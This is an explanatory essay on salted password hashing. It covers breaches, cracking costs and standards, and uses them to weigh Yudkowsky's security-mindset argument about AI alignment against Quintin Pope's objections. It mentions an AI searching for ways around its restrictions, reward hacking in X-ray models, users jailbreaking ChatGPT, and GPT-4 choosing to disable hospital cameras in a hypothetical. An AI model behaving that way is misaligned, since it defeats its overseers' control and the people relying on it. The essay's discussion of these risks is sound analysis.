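# Password hashing and salting as a lesson for AI alignment

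## How salted password hashing works

Password hashing is the standard way for a website to check passwords without storing them. The site combines each password with a salt, a random value that differs from account to account, and runs the result through a one-way hash, a function that is easy to compute but that nobody knows a practical way to reverse. It stores only the salt and the output, so someone who copies the database still has to guess the passwords. The practice developed on the shared computers of the 1960s and 1970s, and NIST, the US standards agency, now requires it in its guidelines. Eliezer Yudkowsky brought it into the discussion of AI alignment (the problem of making an AI system's goals and behaviour what its developers and users intend) in November 2017, when he used it as an example in two dialogues about security.

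### What a thief gets from the file

The simplest way to check passwords is to store a list of them and compare, but anyone who copies the list can log in to every account. The list can also leak by accident. *Password Security* (Morris and Thompson, 1979), a history of the Unix password system, describes one such leak on CTSS, an early computer at MIT that many people used at once from separate terminals. One administrator was editing the password file while another was editing the daily greeting, and a software design error swapped their temporary files. For a time, everyone who logged in got a printout of the password file. Morris and Thompson worried more about lapses that no administrator would notice, and about backup tapes, which anyone with physical access could read.

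A site can encrypt each password with a secret key and decrypt it with the same key, so a thief needs both the file and the key. Adobe, the software company, did this, and thieves stole the file in 2013. KrebsOnSecurity (2013) reported that Adobe had notified 38 million users, that the true number might be closer to 150 million, and that the company had apparently used a single key for all the passwords. Duo, a security firm, counted 130,325,756 encrypted passwords in the file that circulated online.

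The attackers did not get the key, according to *Hashing explained*, but they hardly needed it. Adobe had used the Triple DES cipher in a mode that, as Graham Cluley pointed out, always gives the same output for the same input, so everyone who had chosen the same password had the same entry. The file also held users' password hints in plain text, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Adobe Breach is Far, Far Worse than Originally Thought* reported, so one revealing hint could give away the password of everybody who shared that entry. According to bit-tech's *Adobe data breach far worse than first claimed*, Paul Ducklin of the security company Sophos identified the five most common passwords exactly, along with the 2.75% of users who had picked them, and the exact length of nearly a third of the passwords in the database. He added that salted hashes would have revealed none of this. Adobe had already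 moved most of its systems to hashing by then, and the breached machine was a backup server that it planned to retire.

With hashing there is no key to steal. A common hash function called SHA-256 turns "password" into the same 64-character string, beginning 5e884898, every time and on any computer. Neither the site nor a thief has a function that turns the string back into the password. Educated Guesswork's *A look at password security, Part II* explains that when Facebook wanted to replace an old file of weak hashes, it could not hash the original passwords again because it did not know them. It had to apply new layers of hashing to the old hashes.

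A thief can still guess a likely password, hash it, and look for the result in the file. Plain hashing also has the flaw that hurt Adobe, since equal passwords give equal entries. IBM's *How not to store passwords* describes a leaked file of 1.2 million accounts in which 7,777 users had the same hash, the hash of "123456". One successful guess opens all of those accounts. The thief can also build a big table of passwords and their hashes in advance, then look up each stolen hash in moments.

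The fourth method adds a salt and replaces the fast hash with a deliberately slow one, such as bcrypt or Argon2id. Two people who both choose "123456" now have different entries because their salts differ, and a table of hashes computed in advance is useless. The salt is not secret. It is stored beside the hash, so the thief gets both and can test guesses, but he must run the slow hash separately for each guess on each account.

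Salted hashing doesn't change what the user does. When she registers, her browser sends her password to the site over an encrypted connection. The site generates a new random salt and runs the salt and password together through the slow hash. It stores the salt, the result and the setting that controls how slow the hash is in her row of the database, then discards the password. When she logs in, the site hashes the password she types with the same salt and setting, and compares the result with the stored one. If they match, the site logs her in. The site never reverses a hash, and it doesn't need to store her password because she enters it at each login. Because it doesn't store the password, a well-built site can offer to reset a forgotten one but cannot tell her what it was.

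Salted hashing matters only once an attacker has the password file. Without it, he has to try passwords through the login page, which is called online guessing, and the site can slow him down or lock the account after a few failures. With the file, he can guess offline on his own machines, where, as Educated Guesswork's *A look at password security, Part I* notes, those limits no longer apply. NIST's *Strength of Passwords* concludes that a password has to be orders of magnitude more complex to survive offline guessing than to survive online guessing.

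### A million stolen accounts

Salts and slow hashes do different jobs. Suppose a thief has a file of 1 million accounts and a list of 1 billion likely passwords. If the file has no salts, he can hash each password once and check the result against every account, so the whole file takes 10^9 computations. If every account has its own salt, he has to hash the whole list again for each account, which takes 10^15. Suppose also that his hardware can make 10^11 guesses a second against a fast hash and 1,000 a second against a slow one.

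| What the thief attacks | Fast hash | Slow hash |
|---|---|---|
| Whole file, no salts | 0.01 seconds | under 12 days |
| Whole file, salted | under 3 hours | about 30,000 years |
| One chosen account, salted or not | 0.01 seconds | under 12 days |

The first and last rows are the same, which shows the purpose of a salt. It makes attacking a million accounts take a million times as much work as attacking one. It doesn't slow an attack on a single account that starts from scratch, as Morris and Thompson said of their own version. A slow hash lengthens the attack in every row but doesn't prevent it, and a thief who cares about one particular person will wait 12 days.

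The assumed rates are close to what current hardware can do. CyberInsider's *Argon2 algorithm dramatically slows password cracking by high end GPUs* reports a test by the password-security company Specops on eight Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics cards, the top consumer model. The machine made about 221 billion guesses a second against SHA-256 and about 490 guesses a second against Argon2id. At those rates, cracking the salted file with a fast hash would take about 75 minutes, while cracking the single account protected by a slow hash would take 24 days.

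Guessing rates for slow hashes depend heavily on the cost setting, so published figures can mislead. Specops' *Do AI GPUs Make Password Cracking Faster?* lists 304,800 bcrypt guesses a second for one RTX 5090, but the standard benchmark runs bcrypt at a cost of only 5, and each step up doubles the work. In *RTX 5090 Bcrypt speeds*, a thread on the forum for the cracking program hashcat, maxdha (2025) reports about 9,900 guesses a second from one such card at cost 10, which would fall to roughly 1,200 at cost 13.

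Since a thief can rent more machines, money is a better measure than years. Specops puts the rent of eight such cards at around $5 an hour. At the measured speeds, the salted file costs him about $6 with SHA-256 and about $2.8 billion with Argon2id, and the single account behind Argon2id costs about $2,800. *Evaluating Argon2 Adoption and Effectiveness in Real-World Software* (2025) gives a far more pessimistic estimate, using cryptocurrency mining as a stand-in for password cracking. Its price per Argon2 guess would reduce the $2.8 billion to under $3,000. The paper extrapolates that price from a mining algorithm that only partly resembles Argon2, and it describes its assumptions as pessimistic, so the measured rate deserves more weight. But the two estimates differ by a factor of about a million, so it would be unwise to treat "30,000 years" as a guarantee. Even on the pessimistic figures,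 an Argon2 guess costs nearly four million times as much as a SHA-256 guess.

Salting and slow hashing don't protect someone whose password is "123456". Trying that one password on all one million accounts takes a million slow hashes, or about 17 minutes at 1,000 a second. If the users resemble those in IBM's file, the thief gets into about 6,500 accounts.

Entropy, measured in bits, is the usual measure of how hard a password is to guess. Each bit doubles the number of equally likely possibilities, so 50 bits means about 2^50, or roughly 10^15. The thief's list covers about 30 bits, and a hash that is 10^8 times slower adds the equivalent of 27 bits to every password. The same machine would need about three hours to try every possibility for a 50-bit password with the fast hash, and about 36,000 years with the slow one.

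A password's entropy depends on how someone picked it, so a password can look random and still have little entropy. Morris and Thompson describe an installation that stopped trusting its users to choose passwords and issued them random strings of eight letters and digits. Searching all such strings would have taken 112 years on the computers of the day. But the program that generated the passwords had only a small number of possible starting values, and each produced one password. A friendly user generated every possible output and found all the passwords in about a minute of machine time. At the guessing speed Morris and Thompson give, a minute allows about 48,000 tries, so passwords that seemed to have 41 bits of entropy had fewer than 16.

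### From Unix to the present rules

Unix originally stored passwords in a plaintext file. Morris and Thompson credit the idea of storing a scrambled version to a 1968 book by Maurice Wilkes. Their first scheme adapted a program that imitated a US Army cipher machine from the Second World War. It used the password as the key to encrypt a fixed text and stored the result in the file. Attempts to reverse the function over more than five years had little success, but guessing passwords worked much better. Each guess took 1.25 milliseconds, so trying a dictionary of 250,000 words took five minutes and recovered about a third of the 3,289 passwords they had collected. Counting very short passwords as well, 86% of the collection was weak.

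They responded with a slower function and a 12-bit salt, which has 4,096 possible values. That was enough for a system with hundreds of users, and it made precomputing a dictionary of hashes impractical. It would give little protection to the million accounts above, where about 240 accounts would share each salt and the fast-hash attack would take 41 seconds.

The slow function also let outsiders find out who had an account by timing the login program's refusals. The program at first ran the function only when the user name was valid, so it took half a second longer to refuse a valid name than an invalid one. The fix was to run the function whether or not the name was valid.

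*A Future-Adaptable Password Scheme* (Provos and Mazières, 1999) observes that people's passwords stay as short and predictable as ever while attackers' hardware keeps improving, and shows that any secure scheme must therefore require more computation per guess over time. It introduced bcrypt, which has a setting that a site can raise to make each hash take more computation. According to the paper, the scheme should hold "failing a major breakthrough in complexity theory". The belief that a hash cannot practically be reversed is well tested but unproven. In a 25-year retrospective for USENIX, the computing association, Provos gives rough guessing speeds. Against the old Unix function, they rose from 214,000 guesses a second in 1999 to 6.3 billion in 2022, a factor of about 29,000. Against bcrypt at its lowest common setting, they rose from 62.5 to 184,000, a factor of about 2,900, which a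 site could offset by raising the setting about twelve steps.

NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of its 2025 digital identity guidelines (SP 800-63B-4), sets rules that reflect this history. Sites must salt and hash passwords with a scheme designed for the purpose, using a salt of at least 32 bits. Each hash should require as much computation as the site can handle, and that amount should increase over time. Sites must also limit failed logins and reject new passwords that appear on a list of common or compromised ones. A password must have at least 15 characters if it is the user's only protection. NIST also recommends then hashing or encrypting the result with a secret key stored apart from the database, ideally in special hardware. Someone who steals only the database cannot practically test guesses as long as that key stays secret.

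Many developers consult OWASP, a non-profit that publishes web security guidance, when choosing a slow hash. Its first choice is Argon2id, which uses so much memory per guess that graphics cards lose most of their advantage. Boot.dev gives the OWASP minimum as 19 MiB of memory and two passes over it. The next choice is scrypt, which also uses a lot of memory, according to Vaadata. WorkOS reports that OWASP now regards bcrypt as a fallback for older systems, with a work factor of 10 or more.

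NIST's password guidelines say that sites must not require a mixture of letters, digits and symbols. The previous edition said only that they should not. NIST's reason is that people respond to such requirements in predictable ways, which attackers know. Someone who wanted "password" will choose "Password1", or "Password1!" if the site requires a symbol.

Morris and Thompson had made an early version of this mistake. Their program pressed users to lengthen short passwords, and they wrote that a user who cooperated was "very safe indeed". Stuart Schechter, in an essay excerpted in Schneier on Security's *Good Essay on the History of Bad Password Policies* (2024), objects that they never tested this. He adds that hashing kept administrators from seeing how bad the passwords were until criminals began publishing stolen ones. His second objection seems too strong as a case against hashing, because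 a site can check each new password against a blocklist before hashing it, as NIST now requires.

Hashing doesn't protect a password before it is hashed. If a user types her password into a fake copy of the site, the attacker gets it however securely the real site stores passwords. The real site can also expose it by mistake. In May 2018 Twitter advised all its users, more than 300 million people, to change their passwords. The company hashed passwords with bcrypt, but a bug had been writing them to an internal log before the hashing finished. Anyone who could open the log could read the passwords, even though the hashes in the database were sound. Twitter said that it had found the bug itself and had seen no sign of a breach or misuse.

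## Yudkowsky's argument from the password file

Yudkowsky (2017) presents his argument in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* as a fictional dialogue between Amber, a philanthropist who wants a more reliable internet, and Coral, a computer security professional who keeps correcting her. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment research organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded, also published the dialogue. "Security mindset" is the security expert Bruce Schneier's term for the habit of thinking about how to make things fail. Yudkowsky splits it in two. The easier half, ordinary paranoia, is imagining attacks and blocking each one. The harder half, which Amber names deep security, is guarding against mistakes in one's own assumptions.

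### From a hidden file to a hash

A programmer with ordinary paranoia imagines someone reading the password file, so he puts it in a specially protected part of the disk. Coral is bothered by having to assume that nobody can read the file. The protective code might have bugs, since it runs less often than other code, and someone might be able to get data off the disk without going through that code.

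Amber suggests encrypting the file. Coral answers that the computer then has to keep the key somewhere, and the attacker may steal it too. Even if he doesn't, the system can still reconstruct every password, and he may be able to trick it into doing so. If the system stores only a one-way hash, it cannot reconstruct the passwords for anybody.

Amber still thinks that two hidden things are safer than one. Coral asks why she doesn't hide seven keys in seven places, and Amber finds this silly but can't explain why. It is silly because the seven thefts are not independent. If each hiding place had an independent one-in-ten chance of failing, an attacker would have one chance in ten million of getting all seven keys. But if he also has a one-in-twenty chance of finding a way to read the disk directly, which would give him every key at once, adding keys can't bring the risk below one in twenty.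 Someone who has already found two keys has probably bypassed the file system. Each hiding place also needs more code, which may contain the bug that exposes the disk.

This argument applies to keys that fail together, but not all keys do. Niconiconi, a commenter on Yudkowsky's dialogue, pointed out that cryptographers split a key into shares held by different people, so that a thief has to compromise most of those people separately. NIST's advice to keep an extra secret key in separate hardware works for a similar reason.

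Amber concludes that a good defence makes the system simpler. Coral says this is almost right, but that the defence simplifies the reasoning about the system rather than the system itself. She calls that reasoning the safety story, meaning the chain of factual assumptions behind the belief that a system is safe. With an encrypted file, the story includes a claim that no attacker can get the key or make the system decrypt a password. Hashing makes that claim unnecessary. In his summary on LessWrong's *Security Mindset* tag page, Abram Demski says a good story must have few assumptions, each of them very certain, and a conclusion that guarantees something worth having.

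Coral wants more than one defence. Behind the hash she wants a file system that keeps attackers away from the file, in case the hash is "secretly broken", and then a salt. But she wants a first defence that should hold by itself. If an amateur applies twenty ciphers of his own invention, on the theory that they can't all be bad, she says an intern at the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, will break the result in an afternoon. She also concedes that a shorter story is not always safer, because two true assumptions are better than one false one.

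### Why the danger is optimisation

Amber thinks this is about outwitting a clever enemy. Coral thinks the enemy's hostility matters less than the fact that he is searching for inputs that make the program misbehave. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has about 10^2400 possible inputs. Suppose 10^100 of them make it misbehave. At a billion random inputs a second, it would take about 10^2291 seconds to hit one, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. Someone who understands the program can look for a bad input directly, and may find one.

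Yudkowsky's general term for this is optimisation. A process that searches many possibilities for a particular outcome puts a system under optimisation pressure, because it finds rare states that chance would be very unlikely to reach. The process doesn't have to be malicious or human, so Yudkowsky extends the argument from passwords to AI, though researchers disagree about how much of machine learning it fits.

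Coral fixes faults before anyone has shown that they are dangerous, because nobody can foresee what a search will find. She gives an example from the blog Freedom to Tinker. Companies used to send automatic emails from donotreply@donotreply.com, assuming that replies went nowhere. Then somebody registered the domain and began to receive them, including returned messages that contained bank statements and details of US military sites in Iraq. A sufficiently clever employee could have predicted this, but one who didn't want to depend on where the replies went would have been safe without predicting it.

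Coral also praises the developers of OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, for treating any bug that might crash the system as a critical security hole. Vadim Fomin posted a reply under Yudkowsky's dialogue from an OpenBSD enthusiast, who objected that OpenBSD often crashes programs on purpose. For example, one option in a common text-printing function lets an attacker write to memory. The Linux and macOS manuals warn programmers about it, while OpenBSD stops any program that uses it. This example supports Coral's point better than her own does, because the developers don't have to work out which uses of the option are harmless.

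In the second dialogue, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Amber has invested in a company that builds trading drones and plans to think about security later. She imagines an operating system that gives anyone access, and proposes spending a couple of days adding a password prompt, with properly hashed passwords, to every internet-facing service. Coral replies that this would not make the system secure, because an attacker can ignore the prompt and go after any code that handles his input, or anything that code interacts with. The developers therefore have to build all of it robustly. In 2018, a logging bug at Twitter exposed passwords even though the company's hashes were sound.

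Coral estimates that doing this properly on a new kind of project adds two years or 50% to the development time, whichever is less, and she calls that very optimistic. The project also has to attempt less. She says OpenBSD can't do a tenth of what the popular system Ubuntu does, because OpenBSD's developers can't review that much code so carefully.

### The applications to AI

Yudkowsky interrupts the first dialogue to describe a conversation about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He had been discussing how to measure the rate at which such a system improves itself, so that it wouldn't go too far overnight with nobody watching. The other person thought it unlikely that an AGI would gain power that fast. Yudkowsky replied that nobody should have to guess the speed. He said the developers should have the system suspend itself after a set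 amount of improvement, until a programmer has checked what happened. This rule works the same whether the improvement takes a year or a millisecond.

Yudkowsky treats new capabilities the same way. If an operator watches the system and presses a button when something looks wrong, safety depends on the operator reacting faster than the disaster unfolds. If the system may use a new capability only after an operator has approved it, the operator's reaction time doesn't matter.

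Yudkowsky's third application is that an AGI should never run a search that will hurt people if it finds something. Suppose that an AI system looks for ways around its restrictions, and its developers are confident that there are none. They are safe only as long as the search fails, much as an encrypted password file is safe only as long as nobody finds the key. *AI safety mindset*, an article on Arbital, a site that carried much of his writing on alignment, turns this into a test of whether the system would hurt people if it knew everything and could do anything. If a system fails this test, people are safe from it only because it lacks the knowledge or power to hurt them.

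The first two proposals resemble hashing quite closely. Each removes the need to know a quantity that nobody knows, either the speed of improvement or the speed of a disaster, but adds a new assumption, as hashing does. The suspension rule needs an accurate measure of improvement and a suspension that holds. Yudkowsky acknowledges this, and argues that a system that might malfunction is better than one that hurts people even when it works. But cryptographers have been attacking hash functions for decades, and no measure of an AI system's self-improvement has been tested in a similar way.

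Yudkowsky's third proposal sets a requirement, but he doesn't describe an AI design that never runs a harmful search, so he has no counterpart to the one-way hash. He comes closest at the end of the dialogue, with a sample statement about gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's internal weights during training. The statement is roughly that training will only reach networks with certain properties, and that no network with those properties would work out how to kill the programmer. He doesn't say what the properties are, and he admits that the statement is not yet the kind of neutral fact he is looking for.

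### Fifty bits and a trillion tries

That sample statement comes from an exercise Coral suggests when Amber asks how anyone could learn deep security, though Coral says the advice probably won't work. The exercise is to write down the safety story, check that it includes all the factual assumptions, and then ask whether you believe them.

The assumptions have to be neutral facts. "Nobody can guess the password" only restates what the designer hopes for. Amber tries "too hard to guess" and then "high-enough entropy", but Coral rejects both because "too hard" and "enough" depend on what the designer wants. Coral was hoping to hear that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy and that no attacker can make more than a trillion tries in total. She then splits the second statement into three assumptions: the system rejects tries less than a second apart, the attacker gives up within a month,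 and the attacker opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once.

The arithmetic is correct. A 30-day month has 2,592,000 seconds, so 300,000 connections allow about 7.8 x 10^11 tries, just under a trillion. Against the 1.1 x 10^15 possibilities of a 50-bit password, the attacker has about a 0.07% chance. Even a full trillion tries would give him less than a 0.1% chance.

But Coral's three supporting facts limit only online guessing. The table adds offline guessing at the rates assumed earlier for one well-equipped machine.

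| How the attacker guesses | Tries a second | Time for a trillion tries | Time for all 2^50 possibilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login page, 300,000 connections | 300,000 | 39 days | 119 years |
| Stolen file, fast hash | 10^11 | 10 seconds | about 3 hours |
| Stolen file, slow hash | 1,000 | 32 years | about 36,000 years |

With a fast hash, the thief makes Coral's trillion tries in ten seconds and has the password by the end of the morning. So her bound holds only if nobody reads the file, and hashing was supposed to make that assumption unnecessary. For the same reason, her earlier claim that someone who reads the file still can't produce a working password is too strong, since it holds only for passwords he can't guess.

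Neither character mentions a slow hash, which would mostly repair the story. With one, the thief would need nearly 400 such machines to make a trillion tries in a month. Coral could then assume a limit on the attacker's budget instead of a limit on connections, and ask herself whether she believes that assumption.

She is also imprecise about salts. She wants one in case a user gets a weak password past the system and an attacker reads the file, but a salt doesn't stop the attacker from guessing a weak password on that one account. Arbital is more careful, claiming only that a salt defeats precomputed tables, which can cover trillions of passwords according to Cloudflare's *OPAQUE*. Arbital also mentions a thief attacking a stolen hash with thousands of graphics cards.

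Salting makes more difference with Coral's own numbers. If a million accounts have 50-bit passwords and no salts, a thief can compute a trillion hashes, check each one against every account, and should open about 890 accounts. With salts, each hash tests only one account, so the same trillion hashes give him less than a 0.1% chance of opening any.

Her first statement also has a problem, because entropy, as information theorists define it, is an average. If half of all users pick "password" and the rest pick at random from 2^98 possibilities, the entropy is 50 bits, but guessing "password" opens half the accounts. Coral's arithmetic works only if every password is as hard to guess as a random choice from 2^50 possibilities. A site can't check this by looking at what the user typed, as Morris and Thompson's random-looking strings showed. Coral is right that measuring entropy would be better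 than demanding a capital letter and a digit, but it is much harder.

The exercise still seems useful, since writing down "fewer than 300,000 connections" makes it fairly easy to notice that a thief with the file doesn't need to connect at all. It helps much less with an assumption that nobody thinks to write down. Arbital describes a builder who keeps a program in a fortress and proves mathematically that it answers only "Yep" or "Nope" to a 20-character password. The proof doesn't cover how long the program takes to answer. The program compares passwords one character at a time and stops at the first mistake, so a guess with a correct first character takes slightly longer to fail. An attacker who can measure the delay can find the password one character at a time. With 95 possible characters, he has to compare at most 1,900 guesses instead of searching about 10^39 passwords, although he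 must repeat each guess many times.

### The assumptions that remain

Even a site that uses salts, slow hashes and strong passwords assumes that nobody can reverse the hash. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that keep internet traffic secure. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they are as old as the methods. The companies did not name the affected algorithms. They said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, the newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers.

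Three days earlier, the NSA had urged operators of sensitive US government systems to switch to post-quantum methods quickly. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded from the advisory's wording that 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure most ordinary web connections, are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the agency's older guidance already preferred the same alternatives. Both discussed public-key cryptography, which lets strangers agree on secret keys and sign messages, but password hashes don't use it. In October, Valsorda (2026), in *(Post-Quantum) Cryptographic Right Answers*, still recommended Argon2id or scrypt for passwords and said the SHA-2 family, which includes SHA-256, was fine.

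There is no public evidence that password hashes are affected, although outsiders can't rule it out while the details are secret. But the announcement makes Coral's second line of defence look more sensible. She wanted to keep attackers away from the file in case the hash was secretly broken, and two companies have now found hidden flaws in cryptography that people were relying on.

The site also sees the password at every login and has to handle it safely. A former security consultant who posts as daozaich, commenting under Yudkowsky's dialogue, called the standard login "absolutely horrible" for this reason. He thought 30 bits of entropy were often enough against online guessing. If someone stole the file, he considered any password below 45 bits lost and said that anyone below 80 should feel uncomfortable. Coral's 50 bits are near the bottom of that range. He didn't think any design could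 prevent this, but he thought better designs could prevent many of the leaks that happen before hashing, through a fake site, a malicious script on the real one or a server that leaks its memory.

He first suggested that the browser do the slow hashing. The site sends the salt and a single-use random number, and the browser hashes the password, mixes in the number and sends the result. The site never sees the password, and an eavesdropper can't reuse the reply. But this brings back an old problem, because the browser proves only that it has the stored hash, so a thief who copies the file can log in without guessing anything. In his final version, the browser therefore turns the password into a matching pair of private and public keys. The site stores the public key. After the site proves its identity, the browser proves that it has the private key. A special password box that scripts on the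 page can't read would protect users who type their passwords into a fake site.

*The OPAQUE Augmented Password-Authenticated Key Exchange (aPAKE) Protocol*, by Bourdrez, Krawczyk and colleagues, published in July 2025 as RFC 9807, specifies a login of this general kind that hides the password from the server even at registration. The user's device disguises the password mathematically and sends it to the server, which applies a secret key and returns the result. The device then removes the disguise, leaving a value that depends on both the password and the server's key. It uses this value to recover its own private key and log in. This also fixes a weakness in daozaich's design, which used the user name and site address as the salt, so an attacker could prepare a table for a particular person before stealing the file. An attacker can't do this with OPAQUE without the server's key.

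OPAQUE removes an assumption that salted hashing leaves in place, but it has had limited uptake. According to one software library's documentation, WhatsApp uses the protocol for encrypted backups and Messenger uses it for stored messages. On the web, OPAQUE needs JavaScript in the browser, which the site normally supplies, so users still have to trust the site not to send code that copies their passwords. Bourdrez and colleagues write that their description of OPAQUE "is not a standard" and that offline guessing after a theft remains inevitable.

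OPAQUE also relies on public-key cryptography, which salted hashing doesn't. Vos, Jarecki and Wood (2025), in *Hybrid Post-Quantum Password Authenticated Key Exchange*, warn that OPAQUE would not withstand a quantum computer, and that one of its main components has no known efficient replacement. Their proposed successor was still a draft as of its July 2026 revision. If Valsorda is right about elliptic curves, any version of OPAQUE that uses the 256-bit ones may have a more urgent problem. A site that adopts OPAQUE no longer has to trust itself with passwords, but it does rely on some mathematics that now looks less certain than it did in 2017.

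### Whether deep security is a separate skill

Yudkowsky also claims, through his character Coral, that inventing the hash takes a different kind of thinking from hiding the key, and that many people may never manage it. John Maxwell, who had recently taken a computer security course, disagreed in a comment on the dialogue. He guessed that the two skills lie on a continuum, and thought people could learn much of what Coral treats as talent by studying principles and past failures. He would have expected exam scores in his class to form two clusters if people either had the ability or didn't, but they formed one. He also noted that Schneier, whom Yudkowsky quotes on how hard the mindset is to teach, went straight on to praise a university course that was trying to teach it.

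Maxwell thought that most insecure software came from a lack of even ordinary paranoia. At one company where he had worked, an attacker got in because an engineer had used the standard print function instead of the safe one. Searching the code would have caught the mistake, but nobody had done so.

Amber raises much the same objection in the dialogue, suggesting that Coral's ideas are just cleverer than hers. Coral replies that real categories are often fuzzy, but the two still look to her like different kinds of thinking. She says that whatever one calls the difference, fewer people have deep ideas. This doesn't really answer Maxwell, since a skill can be rare because few people have practised it. His exam scores don't settle the question either, because the exam may have tested mostly ordinary paranoia.

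The argument about passwords doesn't depend on who is right. A system that can't reconstruct its users' passwords has one fewer way to fail, whoever thought of it, and thousands of developers who could never have invented salted hashing now get it from a software library. Coral asks ordinary paranoids only to learn the standard deep ideas and let a professional check their work. The disagreement matters more for a new kind of system, where there are no standard ideas to learn. In the second dialogue, Coral tells Amber that ordinary paranoia "absolutely would not do it" for such a system.

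## The objection that machine learning is not like computer security

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 5%, criticized Yudkowsky's analogy in March 2023. He was responding to a podcast interview in which Yudkowsky had argued that AI was almost certain to end humanity. Pope takes the security mindset to be the claim that intuitions from computer security are a good guide to alignment research, and he sees no reason to believe it. He says most fields aren't like computer security, and that if its way of thinking were useful in many of them, more people would already have practice in it. He considers machine learning so strange that intuitions from any other field are likely to mislead.

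### Rearranging the parts

Pope points out that researchers can swap two neighbouring layers of a neural network and lose little performance. They can train copies of a model on different tasks, record how the weights changed, and add the changes together to get a model that is good at several of the tasks. Subtracting the change for one task makes the model worse at that task. Researchers can also join parts of different models without retraining, and can usually double a model's size or its training data without trouble.

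According to Pope, security designs don't tolerate having their steps reordered. A cryptographic protocol with swapped steps will usually produce nonsense, and at worst it will have a crippling flaw. For example, he says a salt is nearly useless if the site adds it after hashing the password.

A salt adds no protection if the site hashes the bare password and only stores the salt beside the result, because a thief can ignore the salt. But the site could hash the password, mix the salt into the result and hash that again. A precomputed table of hashes then covers only the first step, and the thief has to do the second separately for every guess on every account.

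The order still matters if one of the two hashes is slow. The earlier thief has a million accounts and a billion likely passwords. If the slow hash comes first, without a salt, he runs it once for each password, which takes under 12 days, and the fast salted step adds less than three hours. If the slow hash comes second, with the salt, the same attack takes about 30,000 years. Pope's rule is too general, but he is right that a small rearrangement can ruin a security design.

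Users of the site wouldn't notice the difference, though, because it would still accept the right password and reject wrong ones. The site would have lost only its protection against a thief who has the password file, which ordinary logins don't test. Pope's evidence about neural networks has the same limit as ordinary logins, since researchers swap a model's layers and then check that it still performs its tasks. This shows that the model's abilities are robust. Its values may be robust too, if training stores them in the same way, but none of his examples measures that. The subtraction example is even slightly worrying, because someone who can subtract a skill might also be able to subtract a model's reluctance to do harm.

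### Two meanings of 99%

Pope's more important argument is that alignment usually has no clever adversary. A security measure that blocks 99% of new attacks soon blocks almost none, because attackers learn to use the other 1%. But if a training method produces an AI with human-compatible values 99% of the time, he considers that very close to a full solution, because gradient descent won't change afterwards to make the method less effective.

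He means 99% of training runs, and suggests getting closer to 100% by training several models and having them check each other. If three runs each had an independent 1% chance of failing, at least two would fail only about once in 3,400 attempts. But runs that share the same data and flawed scoring aren't independent, and like Amber's seven hidden keys, they may all fail for the same reason.

A model that behaves well in 99% of *situations* is much less reassuring. If situations came up at random, the model would have a 63% chance of misbehaving at least once in the first hundred. Someone looking for a bad situation will find one sooner. Pope accepts that users do look for them. He says ChatGPT behaved as OpenAI intended in the vast majority of ordinary conversations but quickly failed against a clever prompter.

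He answers that the adversary there is the user and not the model, which "isn't trying to jailbreak itself". He also thinks that good values can't require perfect robustness, since enough pain or exhaustion could make any human act badly. He cares about whether a system steers away from the inputs that would corrupt it. He tested this on GPT-4 with an imaginary hospital scenario involving cameras. In about 20% of its answers, the model wrote that it couldn't control the cameras. In the rest, it turned them off about half the time and almost always wrote that it would alert staff. This is mildly encouraging, but it only shows what a model writes about a hypothetical case.

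Pope adds that a security mindset would be a terrible way to raise children, and he considers human upbringing a better guide than evolution to how an AI might acquire values. Matthew Gray, who posts as Vaniver, replied in a comment that parents do childproof their homes. He conceded that this has little to do with values and pointed instead to Direct Instruction, a teaching method whose designers choose examples carefully so that pupils reliably infer the right rule. Gray also argued that children already have some strategy for learning values from the people around them. This seems the better reply, because an AI system need not have the same strategy.

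### Whether the system thinks back

Gray says the difference between ordinary software engineering and computer security is whether the system is "thinking back". An AI system is supposed to be intelligent, so he thinks researchers should ask, for any alignment method, what happens when the AI thinks about it. A method may work on today's models only because they don't think about it.

Pope answered that the laws governing training are not an intelligent adversary. A misaligned AI would be, and he agreed that a security mindset is appropriate once somebody has built one. But the aim is to avoid building one, and he argued that the possibility of a future misaligned AI doesn't make today's research adversarial.

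Gray agreed that training isn't hostile. He described it as a search through possible programs for one that scores well, and he thought that most ways of scoring would miss the narrow target of an aligned system. In MIRI's dialogue, Coral says that a search can find rare failures without any enemy, and Gray's argument applies this to training. Rogero (2026) gives an example in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review published by MIRI. Researchers trained models to spot pneumonia in chest X-rays, but the models learned to recognise scans from hospitals that had more pneumonia, and they did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

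Pope doesn't deny that this can happen. He told Gray that the real alignment question is how to build an AI that doesn't game its specifications, and he thinks researchers have made enormous progress by first training models on large amounts of text. He cited a study of RoBERTa, a language model that relied on shortcuts after training on a little text but learned to generalise by linguistic rules after training on more. His advice in the post is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions", though he says this isn't easy. The risk therefore depends largely on how often developers reward bad actions by mistake and what the models learn from those rewards.

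### Demanding a demonstration

Pope also argues that security researchers can tell when they have broken something, while alignment researchers mostly can't. His example is "optimization demons", hypothetical patterns that exploit flaws in a search process to keep themselves going. One poster built a 16-dimensional case in which gradient descent produced such a pattern, though any real network has far more dimensions. More than two years later, Ulisse Mini raised the number to 1,000 and got very different results, which weakly suggested that the problem shrinks as dimensions are added. People still disagreed about what either experiment meant.

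The LessWrong author lc proposed a stricter standard in *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism* (2023). The slogan means "proof of concept or get out": hackers give no credit for a feared flaw until somebody has demonstrated it, preferably in a real product but at least in a toy program. lc thinks security needs this rule because people remember the warnings that came true and forget the false alarms, and because researchers benefit financially from alarm. Beginners can also easily invent attacks that sound convincing but fail on some small detail.

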